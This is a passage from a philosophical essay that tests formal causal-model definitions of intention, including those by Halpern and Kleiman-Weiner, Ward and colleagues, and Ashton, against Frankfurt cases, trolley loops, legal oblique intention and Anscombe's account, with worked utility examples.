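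Without the poison, Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith, so Smith would have died anyway and the poisoning fails the but-for test. The poisoning is still an actual cause, because Smith survives without it if we hold fixed that Black did not in fact persuade Jones to shoot. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) also counts the poisoning as a cause under two other definitions of causation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also think it reasonable to assume that Jones intended the death.

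The 2024 definition gives a different answer, as a calculation made for this comparison shows. Suppose Smith's death is worth 10 to Jones, and the trouble of poisoning him subtracts 1. Jones thinks there is a 50% chance that Black is ready to step in. Suppose also, for now, that he does not mind shooting. Poisoning Smith is then worth 9, and not poisoning him is worth 5, because Smith has a 50% chance of dying anyway.

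If we guarantee Smith's death only in the setting where Black is not ready, not poisoning Smith is worth 10, which is more than 9. That setting is therefore a minimal set. Guaranteeing the death where Black is ready adds nothing, since Smith dies there anyway. So Jones intentionally causes the death only if Black is not ready. In Frankfurt's story Black is ready, so the definition implies that Jones did not intentionally cause Smith's death, although he intended it and his poison killed Smith.

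That seems wrong. Ward and colleagues guarantee outcomes in only some settings to exclude luck, as when the spy's signal never reaches the submarines. But the lost signal had no effect on the submarines, whereas the poison killed Smith. The two cases come out the same under the but-for test and different under AC2.

The verdict also depends on how Jones feels about shooting. Suppose he would hate it, so that shooting Smith would subtract 6. Poisoning is still worth 9. The table shows the value of not poisoning Smith under different guarantees. "No shooting" means that Jones does not shoot, just as he wouldn't have if he had poisoned the drink.

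| What we guarantee | Jones does not mind shooting | Jones hates shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 |
| Death if Black is not ready | 10 | 7 |
| Death in both settings | 10 | 7 |
| Death if Black is not ready, and no shooting | 5 | 5 |
| Death in both settings, and no shooting | 10 | 10 |

The combinations not listed are worth at most 5. Only the last row reaches 9 in the right-hand column, so that row is a minimal set, and it includes Smith's death in the setting where Black is ready. In Frankfurt's story, then, Jones intentionally causes the death if he hates shooting but not if he doesn't mind it. It is hard to see why his feelings about shooting should affect whether he killed Smith intentionally with poison.

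The right-hand column also shows a gap in the proof, which depends on the assumption that guaranteeing an outcome changes nothing if the outcome would have happened anyway. This assumption fails when we also guarantee that Jones does not shoot, because Smith would then survive without the poison, so guaranteeing his death makes a difference. The but-for conclusion therefore follows only when we guarantee the outcome on its own.

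We can repair the theorem. Any variables that we guarantee alongside the outcome keep their actual values, so they can serve as the set W in AC2. Here W contains only the fact that Jones did not shoot, and the poisoning is an actual cause, as the theorem requires. But we can't repair Ward and colleagues' corollary that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that every policy would have produced in that setting. When Black is ready, Smith dies under both of Jones's policies, yet the Jones who hates shooting intentionally causes Smith's death.

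A simpler approach would count an outcome as intentionally caused if the agent intended it and the agent's action was an actual cause of it. Jones would then intentionally cause the death regardless of what he thinks of shooting. But this approach inherits any mistakes in the definition of causation. Halpern discusses a second bodyguard, who puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee only because the antidote is already in it, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim survives only because of the antidote, so the antidote is an actual cause of the survival. Halpern accepts that this seems unreasonable, since the bodyguard only removed a danger that he had created. He corrects it by also considering how normal the imagined situation is. The plain but-for test gives the right answer in this case without that correction.

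*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* notes that in most versions of Frankfurt's story, Black would make Jones perform the same action if Jones did not do it himself. Jones then cannot avoid poisoning Smith, even though he does it of his own accord. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an agent who intends an action to have had another one available. If we list only the actions Jones could have performed, their definition implies that he did not intend to poison Smith. To get the right answer, that he did intend it, we have to list the actions he believed were open to him.

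### Intending without causing

An agent can also intend an outcome without causing it, most simply when an attempt fails. AC1 requires the outcome to happen, but the 2018 definition of intention does not.

A doctor whose patient dies during a lung operation intended the patient's survival but did not cause it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the operation did cause the death, which the doctor did not intend. If the cancer would have killed the patient anyway, the operation fails the but-for test for causing the death. It still satisfies AC2, because we can hold fixed the fact that the cancer did not kill the patient, and then the patient lives if we remove the operation.

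An agent can get the intended outcome without causing it. The first bodyguard, whose assassin lost his nerve, might have thought it 20% likely that the coffee contained poison. If, for illustration, the victim's survival is worth 100 to him and adding the antidote subtracts 1, then adding it is worth 99 and leaving it out is worth 80. If the victim were sure to survive either way, leaving it out would be worth 100 and he would not add it, so he intended the survival. But there was no poison, so the antidote alone was not an actual cause of the survival.

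The 2024 definition handles this case well. Under it, the bodyguard intentionally causes the victim's survival only if the coffee is poisonous. If it is not, he was trying to save the victim but did not save anyone.

### Wayward causal chains

In other cases, an agent wants an outcome and causes it, but only by accident. Philosophers call these *wayward causal chains*. In Chisholm's example, a nephew wants to kill his uncle and accidentally runs him over without recognising him. A definition that required only that the agent want the outcome and cause it would count this as an intentional killing.

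Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner answer that the nephew thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle. Given those beliefs, he would have preferred not to run the pedestrian over, so he did not intend the action. Their definition of intended outcomes gives the same result. Its minimality clause also covers the empty set, so an agent can intend an outcome only through an action that was better than every alternative in the reference set before any outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues reach the same conclusion using separate variables for the two deaths.

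Both answers depend on the nephew's ignorance. Suppose instead that he recognises his uncle crossing the road and considers running him over. The thought makes him so nervous that his foot slips onto the accelerator, and the car kills his uncle. Running his uncle over now has the highest expected utility, and the death passes the guarantee test. If we treat the slip as his choice, both definitions imply that he intended to kill his uncle, even though the death was an accident.

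Davidson's climber, whose nerves make him let go of the rope, is in the same position. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that the climber had no alternative by then, and the same reply would work for the movement of the nephew's foot.

Under the 2024 definition, we could separate the climber's decision from the movement of his hand. His hand opens if he decides to let go or if his nerves fail. If his nerves fail and he has not decided to let go, his hand opens whatever he decides, and he does not intentionally cause his companion's fall. This verdict is right, but someone who sees only the hand open can't tell whether he decided to let go.

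Both tests compare how good the options are by the agent's own standards. They don't establish whether that comparison led to what the agent did, and someone can have an excellent reason to do something and still do it by accident. So the accounts solve Chisholm's original case, but not Davidson's.

A causal chain can also depart from the agent's plan after the agent has acted. Suppose Louis plants his bomb to kill Rufus, but it fails to explode, and Rufus trips over it and dies. Louis intended the death and caused it, yet we may hesitate to say that he killed Rufus intentionally. If Louis never considered that Rufus might trip, no setting in his model matches what happened, so the 2024 definition leaves the case undecided.

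If Louis did consider that the bomb might kill Rufus by tripping him, the verdict depends on how much planting the bomb subtracts from Louis's payoff, which should not matter because Rufus dies in the same way. Suppose Louis thought the bomb 90% likely to explode and kill Rufus, 5% likely to trip and kill him, and 5% likely to do nothing, and that Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis. If planting the bomb subtracts 10, planting is worth 85. Guaranteeing the death only where the bomb would explode makes staying at home worth 90, which is more than planting, so Louis does not intentionally cause the death by tripping. If planting subtracts only 2, it is worth 93. Staying at home is then worth more only if we guarantee the death both where the bomb would explode and where it would trip Rufus, for a total of 95, so Louis does intentionally cause the death by tripping.

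We could require the outcome to come about through the means the agent intended. Louis meant the bomb to explode, and it did not. But few plans work out in every detail, and if the explosion had killed Rufus by bringing down the ceiling, we would still want to say Louis killed him intentionally. This requirement would need to specify how closely events must follow the plan, and neither definition tries to do that.

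## Are unavoidable side effects intended?

We can ask how much an agent's plan contains, as well as how closely events must follow it. Suppose a terror bomber says he doesn't need any civilians to die. He needs the enemy to believe, until the war is over, that they are dead, and he would be delighted if they all got up unharmed the day after the surrender. He knows of no way to create that belief except by killing them, but he calls their deaths a side effect.

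The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised this possibility in his Tanner Lectures, published in 1981. Louis, who planted a bomb to get an inheritance, could likewise say that all he needs is a death certificate. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect, closely connected to a bad one that the agent merely foresees. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*.

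### What the bomber needs

The bomber can truthfully say that he would still drop the bombs if the civilians were going to survive but look dead. This seems to show that their deaths were not part of his reason for bombing.

The formal tests give a less simple answer. Suppose, for illustration, that convincing the enemy is worth 10 to the bomber and that flying the raid subtracts 1, so that bombing is worth 9. There are at least two ways to write the equations:

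- **The deaths produce the appearance.** The civilians look dead because they are dead. If their deaths were guaranteed without a raid, the enemy would be convinced, and staying at the base would be worth 10. The deaths pass the guarantee test, so the bomber intends them as a means.
- **The blast produces both.** It kills the civilians, and it also leaves them motionless in the rubble, which is all the enemy can see. Guaranteeing the deaths without the blast would convince nobody, so staying at the base would be worth 0. The deaths fail the test, and the bomber intends only the appearance.

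The two models give the same outcomes if he bombs and if he doesn't. They differ only in what would happen if the civilians died without a raid. Our question to the bomber removed the deaths but kept the appearance, so we were assuming the second model.

### Replies to the problem

McMahan (1994), in *Revising the doctrine of double effect*, explains that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if agents intend only what they believe is strictly necessary for their ends, because they can then describe almost any harm as a side effect.

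We could insist on the first model and say that the bomber intends to kill as a means of making people look dead. McMahan points out that we may then have to say that some people who kill in self-defence also intend to kill, which we may not want to say. Suppose someone's only defence against a murderous attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas hold that she can intend merely to stop the attacker while foreseeing that she will kill him, and McMahan finds this plausible. But if the bomber kills in order to make people look dead, she seems to kill in order to stop her attacker. A counterfactual test gives the same result in both cases unless we can justify writing their equations differently.

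Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, changes the doctrine instead. His version counts against any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will harm them, even if the agent doesn't intend the harm. He thinks such choices are harder to justify because they treat the victim as available for the agent's purposes. The bomber intends the civilians to look dead, and he uses them to frighten the enemy. On Quinn's view, this is enough to count against the bombing, whichever model we choose.

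Quinn permits these choices only when the benefit is greater than he would require for the same harm as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his version covers too much. Defenders of double effect often say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades does not intend his own death. The philosopher Shelly Kagan replies that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm. The encyclopedia concludes that we should say the same of the soldier himself. If his act is still permissible, the reason cannot be that the harm was a side effect.

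Others have tried to separate close effects from distant ones. The encyclopedia's example is two operations that save a pregnant woman's life, an abortion and a hysterectomy for cancer. Some Catholic moralists allow only the hysterectomy. One critic sees no reason why the death of the fetus would not be a side effect in both operations, and another sees no reason why it would not be a means in both. According to the encyclopedia, no clear resolution has emerged.

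### A trolley on a loop

The problem of closeness arises for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in the loop version of the trolley case, where the trolley would circle back to the five people if it did not collide with the man on the side track. People usually judge pulling the lever less permissible in this version than in the original.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops before reaching the five. The hit causes both his death and the stop. On their definition, an agent who pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him. When they use a single variable for the hit and the death, the same definition implies that she intends to kill him.

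The table compares both models with a third, in which hitting the man stops the trolley only if the agent has pulled the lever. The third model and all the numbers are original to this comparison. Saving the five is worth 50, the man's death −10, and the effort of pulling the lever −1, so pulling it is worth 39 in every model. The entries give the value of *not* pulling it.

| What we guarantee | Separate variables; any hit stops the trolley | Separate variables; a hit stops it only with the lever pulled | One variable for hit and death |
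|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hit | 40 | −10 | 40 |
| The man's death | −10 | −10 | 40 |
| The trolley stopping | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An outcome passes if its entry is at least 39. In the first model, the hit passes and the death does not, because a death without a hit saves nobody. In the last model, the hit and the death are the same event, so the death passes too.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the single variable suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This fits the rule that the model should contain the agent's own view of the situation, but it has an awkward result when two agents are both certain that the man will die and only one can imagine him surviving the collision. Only the agent who cannot imagine this intends to kill him, although both expect the same thing and pull the same lever for the same reason.

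In the middle model, even the hit fails the test for intention. If the agent leaves the lever alone, the trolley runs down the main track, so guaranteeing a hit on the side track would add a death without saving any of the five. The agent therefore counts as intending only that the trolley stop, although she is relying on the man's body to stop it. The 2024 definition gives the same result, because it uses the same inequality and this example has only one setting.

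We might object that the middle model misdescribes the guarantee. If "the hit" means that the runaway trolley strikes the man, then guaranteeing the hit puts the trolley on the side track, where the collision would stop it, and the first model is correct. If it means only that something as heavy as a trolley strikes him, the middle model is correct. As with the bomber, the models differ only in what happens under an intervention, so the agent may never have had a reason to choose between them.

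### Kamm's reading of the loop

Kamm holds that someone who pulls the lever in the loop case acts because the trolley will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. The middle model yields the same result, because the hit is worth nothing to the agent unless she pulls the lever, just as the friends' indebtedness was worth nothing to Kamm's party host without the party.

The deletion test counts the hit as intended in all three models. If the agent pulls the lever and the trolley does not hit the man, it goes round the loop and kills the five. Pulling the lever is then worth −1, less than the 0 she gets by leaving it alone.

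The loop nevertheless differs from the party. The agent at the lever wants to save the five, and the collision saves them, whereas the friends' indebtedness doesn't produce the fun the host wants. This difference supports Liao's doubt that Kamm's distinction applies to the loop. It also counts against the guarantee test, because in the middle model the hit is a means but fails the test.

Quinn's revision can't make up for this failure by itself, because it depends on an intention to affect the victim, and the test finds none in the middle model. If the test had counted the hit as intended, Quinn could have objected to pulling the lever without showing that the agent also intended the death.

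### The bomb on the plane

A version of this problem also arises in law. The case of the owner who bombs his own plane for the insurance comes from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales.

Ashton models this case with variables for the bomb being on the plane, the explosion, the payment, the deaths and the owner's alternative of going shopping. He concludes that the owner intends the first three but not the deaths. His test uses a set that contains all these four outcomes, but that set cannot be minimal because the payment passes the test without the others. We can check his conclusion by testing each outcome separately. With the same values as before (payment 100, deaths −30, shopping 1), planting the bomb is worth 70.

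| What we guarantee if the owner goes shopping | Value of shopping | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The payment | 100 + 1 = 101 | Yes |
| The explosion | 100 − 30 + 1 = 71 | Yes |
| The bomb being on the plane | 100 − 30 + 1 = 71 | Yes |
| The deaths | −30 + 1 = −29 | No |

The payment, the explosion and the bomb being on the plane each pass the test alone, so each is a minimal set and the owner intends all three. He doesn't intend the deaths, because they fail the test alone and any larger set that passes already contains one of the other three, so it isn't minimal. This holds however much he minds the deaths, as long as he would still rather plant the bomb than go shopping.

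Again, the result depends on how we choose the variables. If we use one variable for both the explosion and the deaths, on the grounds that nobody survives a plane blowing up in mid-air, that variable passes the test and the owner directly intends to kill everyone on board.

### What the law requires

A court can convict the owner without settling whether the explosion and the deaths are one event or two, because English law has a second category, oblique intention, which is enough for murder in some cases. Under the *Woollin* direction, which Ashton quotes, jurors may infer the necessary intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this.

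The first condition concerns the facts and the second concerns the defendant's beliefs. Suppose the owner believes the plane will be full, but the airline has decided to fly it empty by remote control. He thinks the deaths are certain when they are impossible. Read literally, the *Woollin* direction would not allow a jury to infer from his foresight that he intended the deaths, whereas a definition that uses only his beliefs would count them as obliquely intended.

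By contrast, under a Home Office draft bill that the Law Commission reprinted in 2015, a person also intends a result that is not his purpose if he knows that the result would normally occur if he achieved his purpose. We therefore ask how likely the deaths are if the owner gets his money, not how likely they are overall.

In the United States, many states have adopted at least part of the Model Penal Code, a model statute by the American Law Institute. It separates four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Purpose corresponds roughly to direct intention. A person acts with *knowledge* of a result if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. The Code can therefore treat a foreseen death as serious without calling it intended. English lawyers debate whether the plane's owner intended the deaths, but under the Code the prosecution can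 say he caused them knowingly.

### A definition of oblique intention

Ashton adds a definition of oblique intention to the 2018 account. The agent must directly intend some outcome, and the side effect must concern a different variable. The side effect is then obliquely intended if at least one of two conditions holds:

- (a) Pr(side effect, if the agent does a) > C.
- (b) Pr(side effect, given the intended outcome, if the agent does a) > C.

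All the probabilities are the agent's own. C is a threshold between 0 and 1. Ashton doesn't fix its value, but it would have to be close to 1 to match "virtually certain".

Clause (b) serves the same purpose as the draft bill's wording. Ashton illustrates it with the bomb that has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The deaths also have a probability of 1.5%, so they fail clause (a). But the insurer pays only if the plane explodes, and the explosion kills everyone. Given the payment, the deaths have a probability of 1, so they satisfy clause (b) whatever the threshold.

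With the values above, planting even this bomb would be slightly better for the owner than shopping, with an expected value of 0.015 × 70 = 1.05 compared with 1. The table compares this bomb with one that is sure to explode.

| Standard | Reliable bomb | Bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding |
|---|---|---|
| *Woollin*: the deaths are virtually certain to result from the action | Met | Not met |
| Model Penal Code: the conduct is practically certain to cause the deaths | Met | Not met |
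| Draft bill: the deaths would occur if the owner achieved his purpose | Met | Met |
| Ashton's clause (a) | Met | Not met |
| Ashton's clause (b) | Met | Met |

The draft bill and clause (b) seem right on this point. Direct intention does not depend on the odds of success, and an owner who uses an unreliable bomb has accepted the deaths as part of succeeding just as fully as one whose bomb is reliable.

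### Problems with the definition

Because neither clause mentions utility, Ashton suggests that oblique intention may be easier to establish than direct intention. This is true of clause (a) if we know that the agent intended something else. For clause (b), we must know which outcome the agent intended, so we first have to test for direct intention.

The clauses also leave out causation. Suppose the airport is going to demolish an old hangar tomorrow, whatever the owner does, and our model includes a variable for the demolition. The demolition is certain if he plants the bomb, so it satisfies clause (a), and he obliquely intends a demolition he does not cause. Ashton acknowledges a milder oddity in his own example, where the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping. We can exclude the demolition by requiring the action to be an actual cause of the side effect. *Woollin* and the Model Penal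 Code already require the defendant's conduct to cause the result.

Results that the agent is trying to prevent pose a harder problem. Ward and colleagues take from Ashton the case of a robot surgeon that removes a brain tumour. The patient will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. Suppose surgery gives a 2% chance of survival. Death then has a probability of 98%, which would satisfy clause (a) with a threshold of 95%. Ashton's definition excludes the death because it requires a side effect to concern a different variable from the intended result. The robot intends the patient's survival, which is a value of the same variable as death.

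But this solution works only if we use a single variable for everything that amounts to the patient's death. If we add another variable for whether the patient's heart stops for good during surgery, and almost all such patients die that way, that result may also exceed the threshold. The robot would then obliquely intend the heart to stop, although it operated to keep the patient alive. We could avoid this by extending the exclusion to any result that would prevent what the agent directly intends.

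### Does oblique intention solve the problem of closeness?

Ashton's definition makes the choice of variables matter much less in the case of the plane's owner. He obliquely intends the deaths if we model them separately from the explosion, and directly intends them if we model the two together. Where the law treats both kinds of intention alike, this difference doesn't affect his legal position. The same is true for the bomber who wants his victims to look dead, and for the agent in the loop case under any of the three models.

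However, the definition gives the same result for agents whom the doctrine of double effect was meant to protect. If a tactical bomber is certain that civilians near his target will die, he obliquely intends their deaths. Someone who diverts a trolley onto an ordinary side track also obliquely intends the death of the man on it, even though hitting him doesn't help to save the five. We therefore can't use oblique intention to distinguish these agents from the terror bomber.

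Ashton accepts that a theory of intention cannot settle culpability by itself. A surgeon who performs a risky operation to save a life may do great harm, and on some accounts intends it directly, but is not culpable. Ashton would excuse the surgeon through double effect or the defence of necessity, which can excuse intentional actions. So the agent at the ordinary trolley switch may have intended the death, in the legal sense, and still have been right to pull the lever.

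He also notes that legal writers use "oblique intention" inconsistently. Some apply it to intermediate steps that the agent needs but doesn't want for their own sake, such as the explosion, while others count those steps as directly intended. In the first usage, the owner obliquely intends both the explosion and the deaths, although he needed only the explosion in order to be paid.

### Seven requirements

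Ashton has also proposed seven requirements for a definition of intention that could apply to algorithms. Ward and colleagues list them in an appendix, and argue that their own definition meets all but the sixth and that the 2018 definition falls short on several. The verdicts in the table are based on the examples in this and earlier sections, and some differ from theirs.

| Requirement | 2018 definition | 2024 definition |
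|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent must foresee that its action can cause the outcome | Yes, with suitable variables | Yes |
| 2. The outcome need not be likely | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The agent's own beliefs determine what it foresees and what it thinks it can cause | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Intention does not depend on success | Yes | Only with a repair |
| 5. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | Not always | Not always |
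| 6. An agent can obliquely intend a side effect | No | No |
| 7. An agent intends the results of future actions only if it is committed to those actions | Not addressed for single actions | Yes, if choosing a policy counts as commitment |

To meet the first requirement, the 2018 definition needs separate variables for what the agent can and cannot influence. Without them, it may imply that a recommender intends its users to fall asleep. To meet the fourth, the 2024 definition needs the repair suggested for Bob's garage, under which an agent intends an outcome if it intentionally causes that outcome in at least one setting it thinks possible.

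Ashton's clauses meet the sixth requirement by adding a category to the 2018 definition. A better test of the agent's reasons could not have met this requirement, because an obliquely intended death is not one of the agent's reasons for acting.

The result for the fifth requirement is more surprising, because Ward and colleagues present means-end consistency as a strength of their definition. The test does identify every step in their example of the robot that fetches coffee. But in the middle model of the loop, the agent intends to stop the trolley, can stop it only by hitting the man, and does not count as intending the hit. The guarantee test can miss a necessary means if it is useful only in combination with the action itself.

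Ashton suggests explicitly requiring that a path of intended steps connect the action to the intended outcome. This isn't quite enough for the loop. In the middle model, a hit works only if she has pulled the lever, so the diagram also has an arrow straight from the lever to the stop, and that path has no intermediate steps to check.

We could instead count something as a means if the agent causes it and the action would not have produced the intended end without it. The hit then qualifies in all the models, because if the agent pulls the lever and the trolley misses the man, the trolley does not stop. The indebtedness of Kamm's party guests does not qualify, because the host would have had his fun without it. But if we model the hit and the death separately, the man's death does not count as a means, because the trolley would have stopped even if he had survived the hit.

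## How does Anscombe's account differ?

The formal tests define intention by what an agent would do if its situation were changed. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) has been hugely influential in the philosophy of action, starts instead with a question we might ask anyone we see doing something: "Why are you doing that?" Her account often gives the same answers as the guarantee test.

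### When "Why?" applies

Anscombe defines an intentional action as one to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. The question does not apply in this sense if the answer gives only a cause. For example, someone who knocks a cup off a table because a noise startled him can tell us why it happened, but being startled was not his reason for doing it.

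An agent can also reject the question by saying that he didn't know he was doing it. For example, a man sawing a plank may not know that his saw is squeaking. Someone whose body jerks as he falls asleep can reject the question too. Anscombe points out that he can feel the jerk without looking, but has no such direct knowledge of what caused it. She doesn't simply call the jerk involuntary, because that would assume the distinction she is trying to explain.

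Someone who answers "for no particular reason" does not reject the question "Why?", just as someone who answers "none" does not reject the question of how much money he has in his pocket. Doodling for no particular reason can therefore be intentional.

Anscombe notes that it would be circular to explain the special sense of "Why?" as a request for a reason for acting, and then explain a reason for acting as whatever answers that question. She therefore describes the range of answers that count, which may mention something in the future that the agent wants to bring about, something in the past ("he killed my brother"), or a motive that interprets the action ("out of friendship"). The formal accounts avoid the circle by starting from probabilities and utilities, but they cover only answers about the future.

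### Knowledge without observation

On Anscombe's account, someone who acts intentionally knows what he is doing without having to observe it, much as he knows the position of his limbs. She calls this *practical knowledge*, and it resembles the shopping list of a man who is followed by a detective writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record.

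It is hard to see how this can be knowledge when the performance goes wrong. Ozaltun quotes the philosopher John McDowell's view that an agent has such knowledge only if what he says he is doing is really happening. The best-known objection is in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may not know that he is succeeding, yet if he succeeds, he makes them intentionally. The formal definitions of an intended outcome fit this case because they require only that the agent think success possible.

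Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate condition for intending an *action* has the opposite problem, because it doesn't require the agent to know about the action. Suppose a man taps his foot throughout a concert without noticing. He could have kept still, and keeping still would have been no better for him, so he meets the condition. Anscombe would say that he did not tap his foot intentionally. We could exclude the tapping on the grounds that it was never his decision, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do for the climber who lets go of a rope by accident, but we would need something like Anscombe's question to find out which of his movements were decisions.

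### The man at the pump

Anscombe's main example is a man pumping poisoned water into the cistern of a house. In her full version, the inhabitants lead a murderous government. Someone has poisoned the source to kill them and bring better people to power, and has told the man at the pump about the plan.

The man is moving his arm up and down, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. Anscombe holds that this is one action with four descriptions. Each description after the first gives the intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is operating the pump. If we then ask why he is doing that, he can say that he is replenishing the supply. The pump also clicks, and the man casts a shadow on the rocks, but neither fact is an answer to these questions.

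To apply the guarantee test, we have to replace the descriptions with separate events. The man's arm moves, which works the pump, which fills the cistern, which kills the inhabitants. Suppose their deaths are worth 10 to him and the effort of pumping subtracts 1, so pumping is worth 9.

We can compare him with a hired man who also knows about the poison but is only doing his job. His employer pays him if the cistern fills. The pay is worth 10 to him, the deaths are worth 0, and pumping is again worth 9. The numbers are illustrative, and the entries give the value of *not* pumping.

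| What we guarantee | The conspirator | The hired man |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The pump works | 10 | 10 |
| The cistern fills | 10 | 10 |
| The inhabitants die | 10 | 0 |
| The employer pays | 0 | 10 |
| The pump clicks | 0 | 0 |

In the conspirator's case, the outcomes that pass the test are those in Anscombe's last three descriptions of what he does. The first description, moving his arm, is of his decision, which falls under the separate condition for actions. The clicking correctly fails the test.

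Anscombe agrees that the hired man intends to fill the cistern and collect his pay, but not to kill anyone. On her account, the poisoning is not intentional if he truthfully says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, though this answer would not clear him of murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, counts the poisoning as intentional though not intended.

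The arrows in the causal diagram, not the table, put the outcomes in order, and the modeller has to draw those arrows before applying the test. Anscombe gets the order from the man's answers. She also distinguishes what he is already doing (poisoning the inhabitants) from what he is acting to bring about (better government). The guarantee test treats both simply as outcomes.

### What the agent says

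Because Anscombe relies on the agent's answer, her account can handle someone who has several reasons. The student who studies for good grades and a job can say that she wants both, although neither formal definition counts the job as intended. Louis, who would have planted his bomb just to kill Rufus, could admit that he was also trying to kill Sibella.

An agent can lie, however, so Anscombe does not treat his word as final. The hired man's claim to be doing his usual job is credible only if pumping really is his usual job and he does nothing unusual to help the poisoning. If he distracts an inhabitant who is about to notice something wrong with the water, we have good reason to doubt him. The guarantee test could provide the same check. Distracting the inhabitant takes effort, and a man who wanted her dead would no longer bother if she were going to die anyway.

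Anscombe also comes close to the deletion test. She holds that someone cannot claim to be doing one thing in order to bring about another while admitting that the second won't happen if he does the first. But this check can only rule out an intention. Kamm's party host passes it because he expects his friends to feel indebted, and we would still have to ask him why he is holding the party.

Ward and colleagues want a definition that we can test on behaviour, which would be useful for agents that cannot give a trustworthy account of why they act. Anscombe does not restrict intention to agents that can speak. When we say that a cat is stalking a bird, we already say that it is crouching and creeping in order to catch the bird. But Anscombe offers no procedure for settling disputes about such descriptions.

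### Directing one's intention

Anscombe rejects as "obvious bosh" the idea that the conspirator can change his intention by telling himself that he only means to fill the cistern. Some moralists have thought that a person can "direct" his intention in this way, and so avoid intending the harm he does.

A defender of the guarantee test can agree with Anscombe that the speech fails, and can explain why. The speech doesn't change what the conspirator believes about the water or what the deaths are worth to him, so he would still stop pumping if the inhabitants were going to die anyway. To change the verdict, he would have to stop wanting them dead or find another reason that was enough to keep him pumping, and he can't do either just by talking to himself.

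This reply works only if the conspirator can't also choose the variables. If he may describe the harm as separate from the event he needs, he can still redirect his intention by redrawing the diagram, which is the problem of closeness again. The best answer is that the diagram must match how he would choose in a range of situations, including ones where one event happens without the other. He can't change those choices by making a speech either. But if he has no settled preference about such situations, this answer doesn't determine whether he intends the harm.

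### Having a reason and acting on it

Anscombe denies that an intention is an extra feature that accompanies an action and makes it intentional. The man's arm movement is intentional when described as pumping, but not when described as casting a shadow. An inner event that merely accompanied the movement could not explain this difference, because it would be present whichever description we used. She also denies that an intention causes the action that carries it out.

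Many philosophers shared this view of reasons until 1963, when Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with making the causal view dominant again. On his account, an agent's *primary reason* consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping it will do so. If flipping the switch also alerts a prowler he doesn't know about, his reason does not explain the action under the description "alerting the prowler".

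Davidson argues that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that being the reason *why* he performed it. The word "because" must therefore mean more than that the reason makes the action sensible, and Davidson thinks the missing element is causation. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, say his main argument is that there is no real alternative, which makes it vulnerable to any other explanation of "because".

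The guarantee test is closer to Davidson than to Anscombe. Its utilities correspond to his attitudes, and its equations and probabilities to his beliefs. It also has no separate variable for the intention itself, which fits his claim in 1963 that "the intention with which James went to church" does not name a state or event. (He later gave up part of this claim, after deciding that intending to act was the basic notion.)

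Yet his argument about "because" also counts against the test. Suppose that hearing the choir and pleasing his mother are each worth 6 to James, and getting up early subtracts 5, so going to church is worth 7. If only one benefit were guaranteed whether or not he went, staying in bed would be worth 6, and he would still go. If both were guaranteed, staying in bed would be worth 12, and he would stay. The test implies that he intends both. But perhaps this Sunday he went only for the music, and his mother never crossed his mind. He would then have had the second reason without acting on it, but the test would still imply that he intended both.

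If we left his mother out of the utility function because she made no difference, the function would wrongly predict that he would not go on a Sunday when the choir was away. He would have gone for her sake. We would also have to know which reason he acted on before we could write the function.

Causation alone does not solve the problem. In Davidson's own example, a climber's reason for letting go causes him to let go, but only by upsetting him. Anscombe was among those who thought causal theories could not exclude such cases.

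Some recent philosophers have developed her view instead. Michael Thompson argues that intending to do something is a way of already being engaged in doing it, however little progress one has made. We can then explain one action by another, as in "he is pumping because he is poisoning them", without mentioning an inner state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a difficult case for this view, in which someone intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. It is odd to say he is engaged in walking home by the shortest route when he no longer can. The guarantee test handles this case well because it uses his beliefs. If he were going to get home by the shortest route whichever way he turned, he would have no reason to prefer this turning.

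### Revenge, gratitude and idle actions

Suppose a man shoots his brother's killer and says, "I killed him because he killed my brother." Anscombe calls revenge, like gratitude, a *backward-looking motive*. Such a motive concerns something past, but it differs from a mere cause because the ideas of good and harm are part of it. He must see the earlier killing as a harm and his own act as harming the killer in return.

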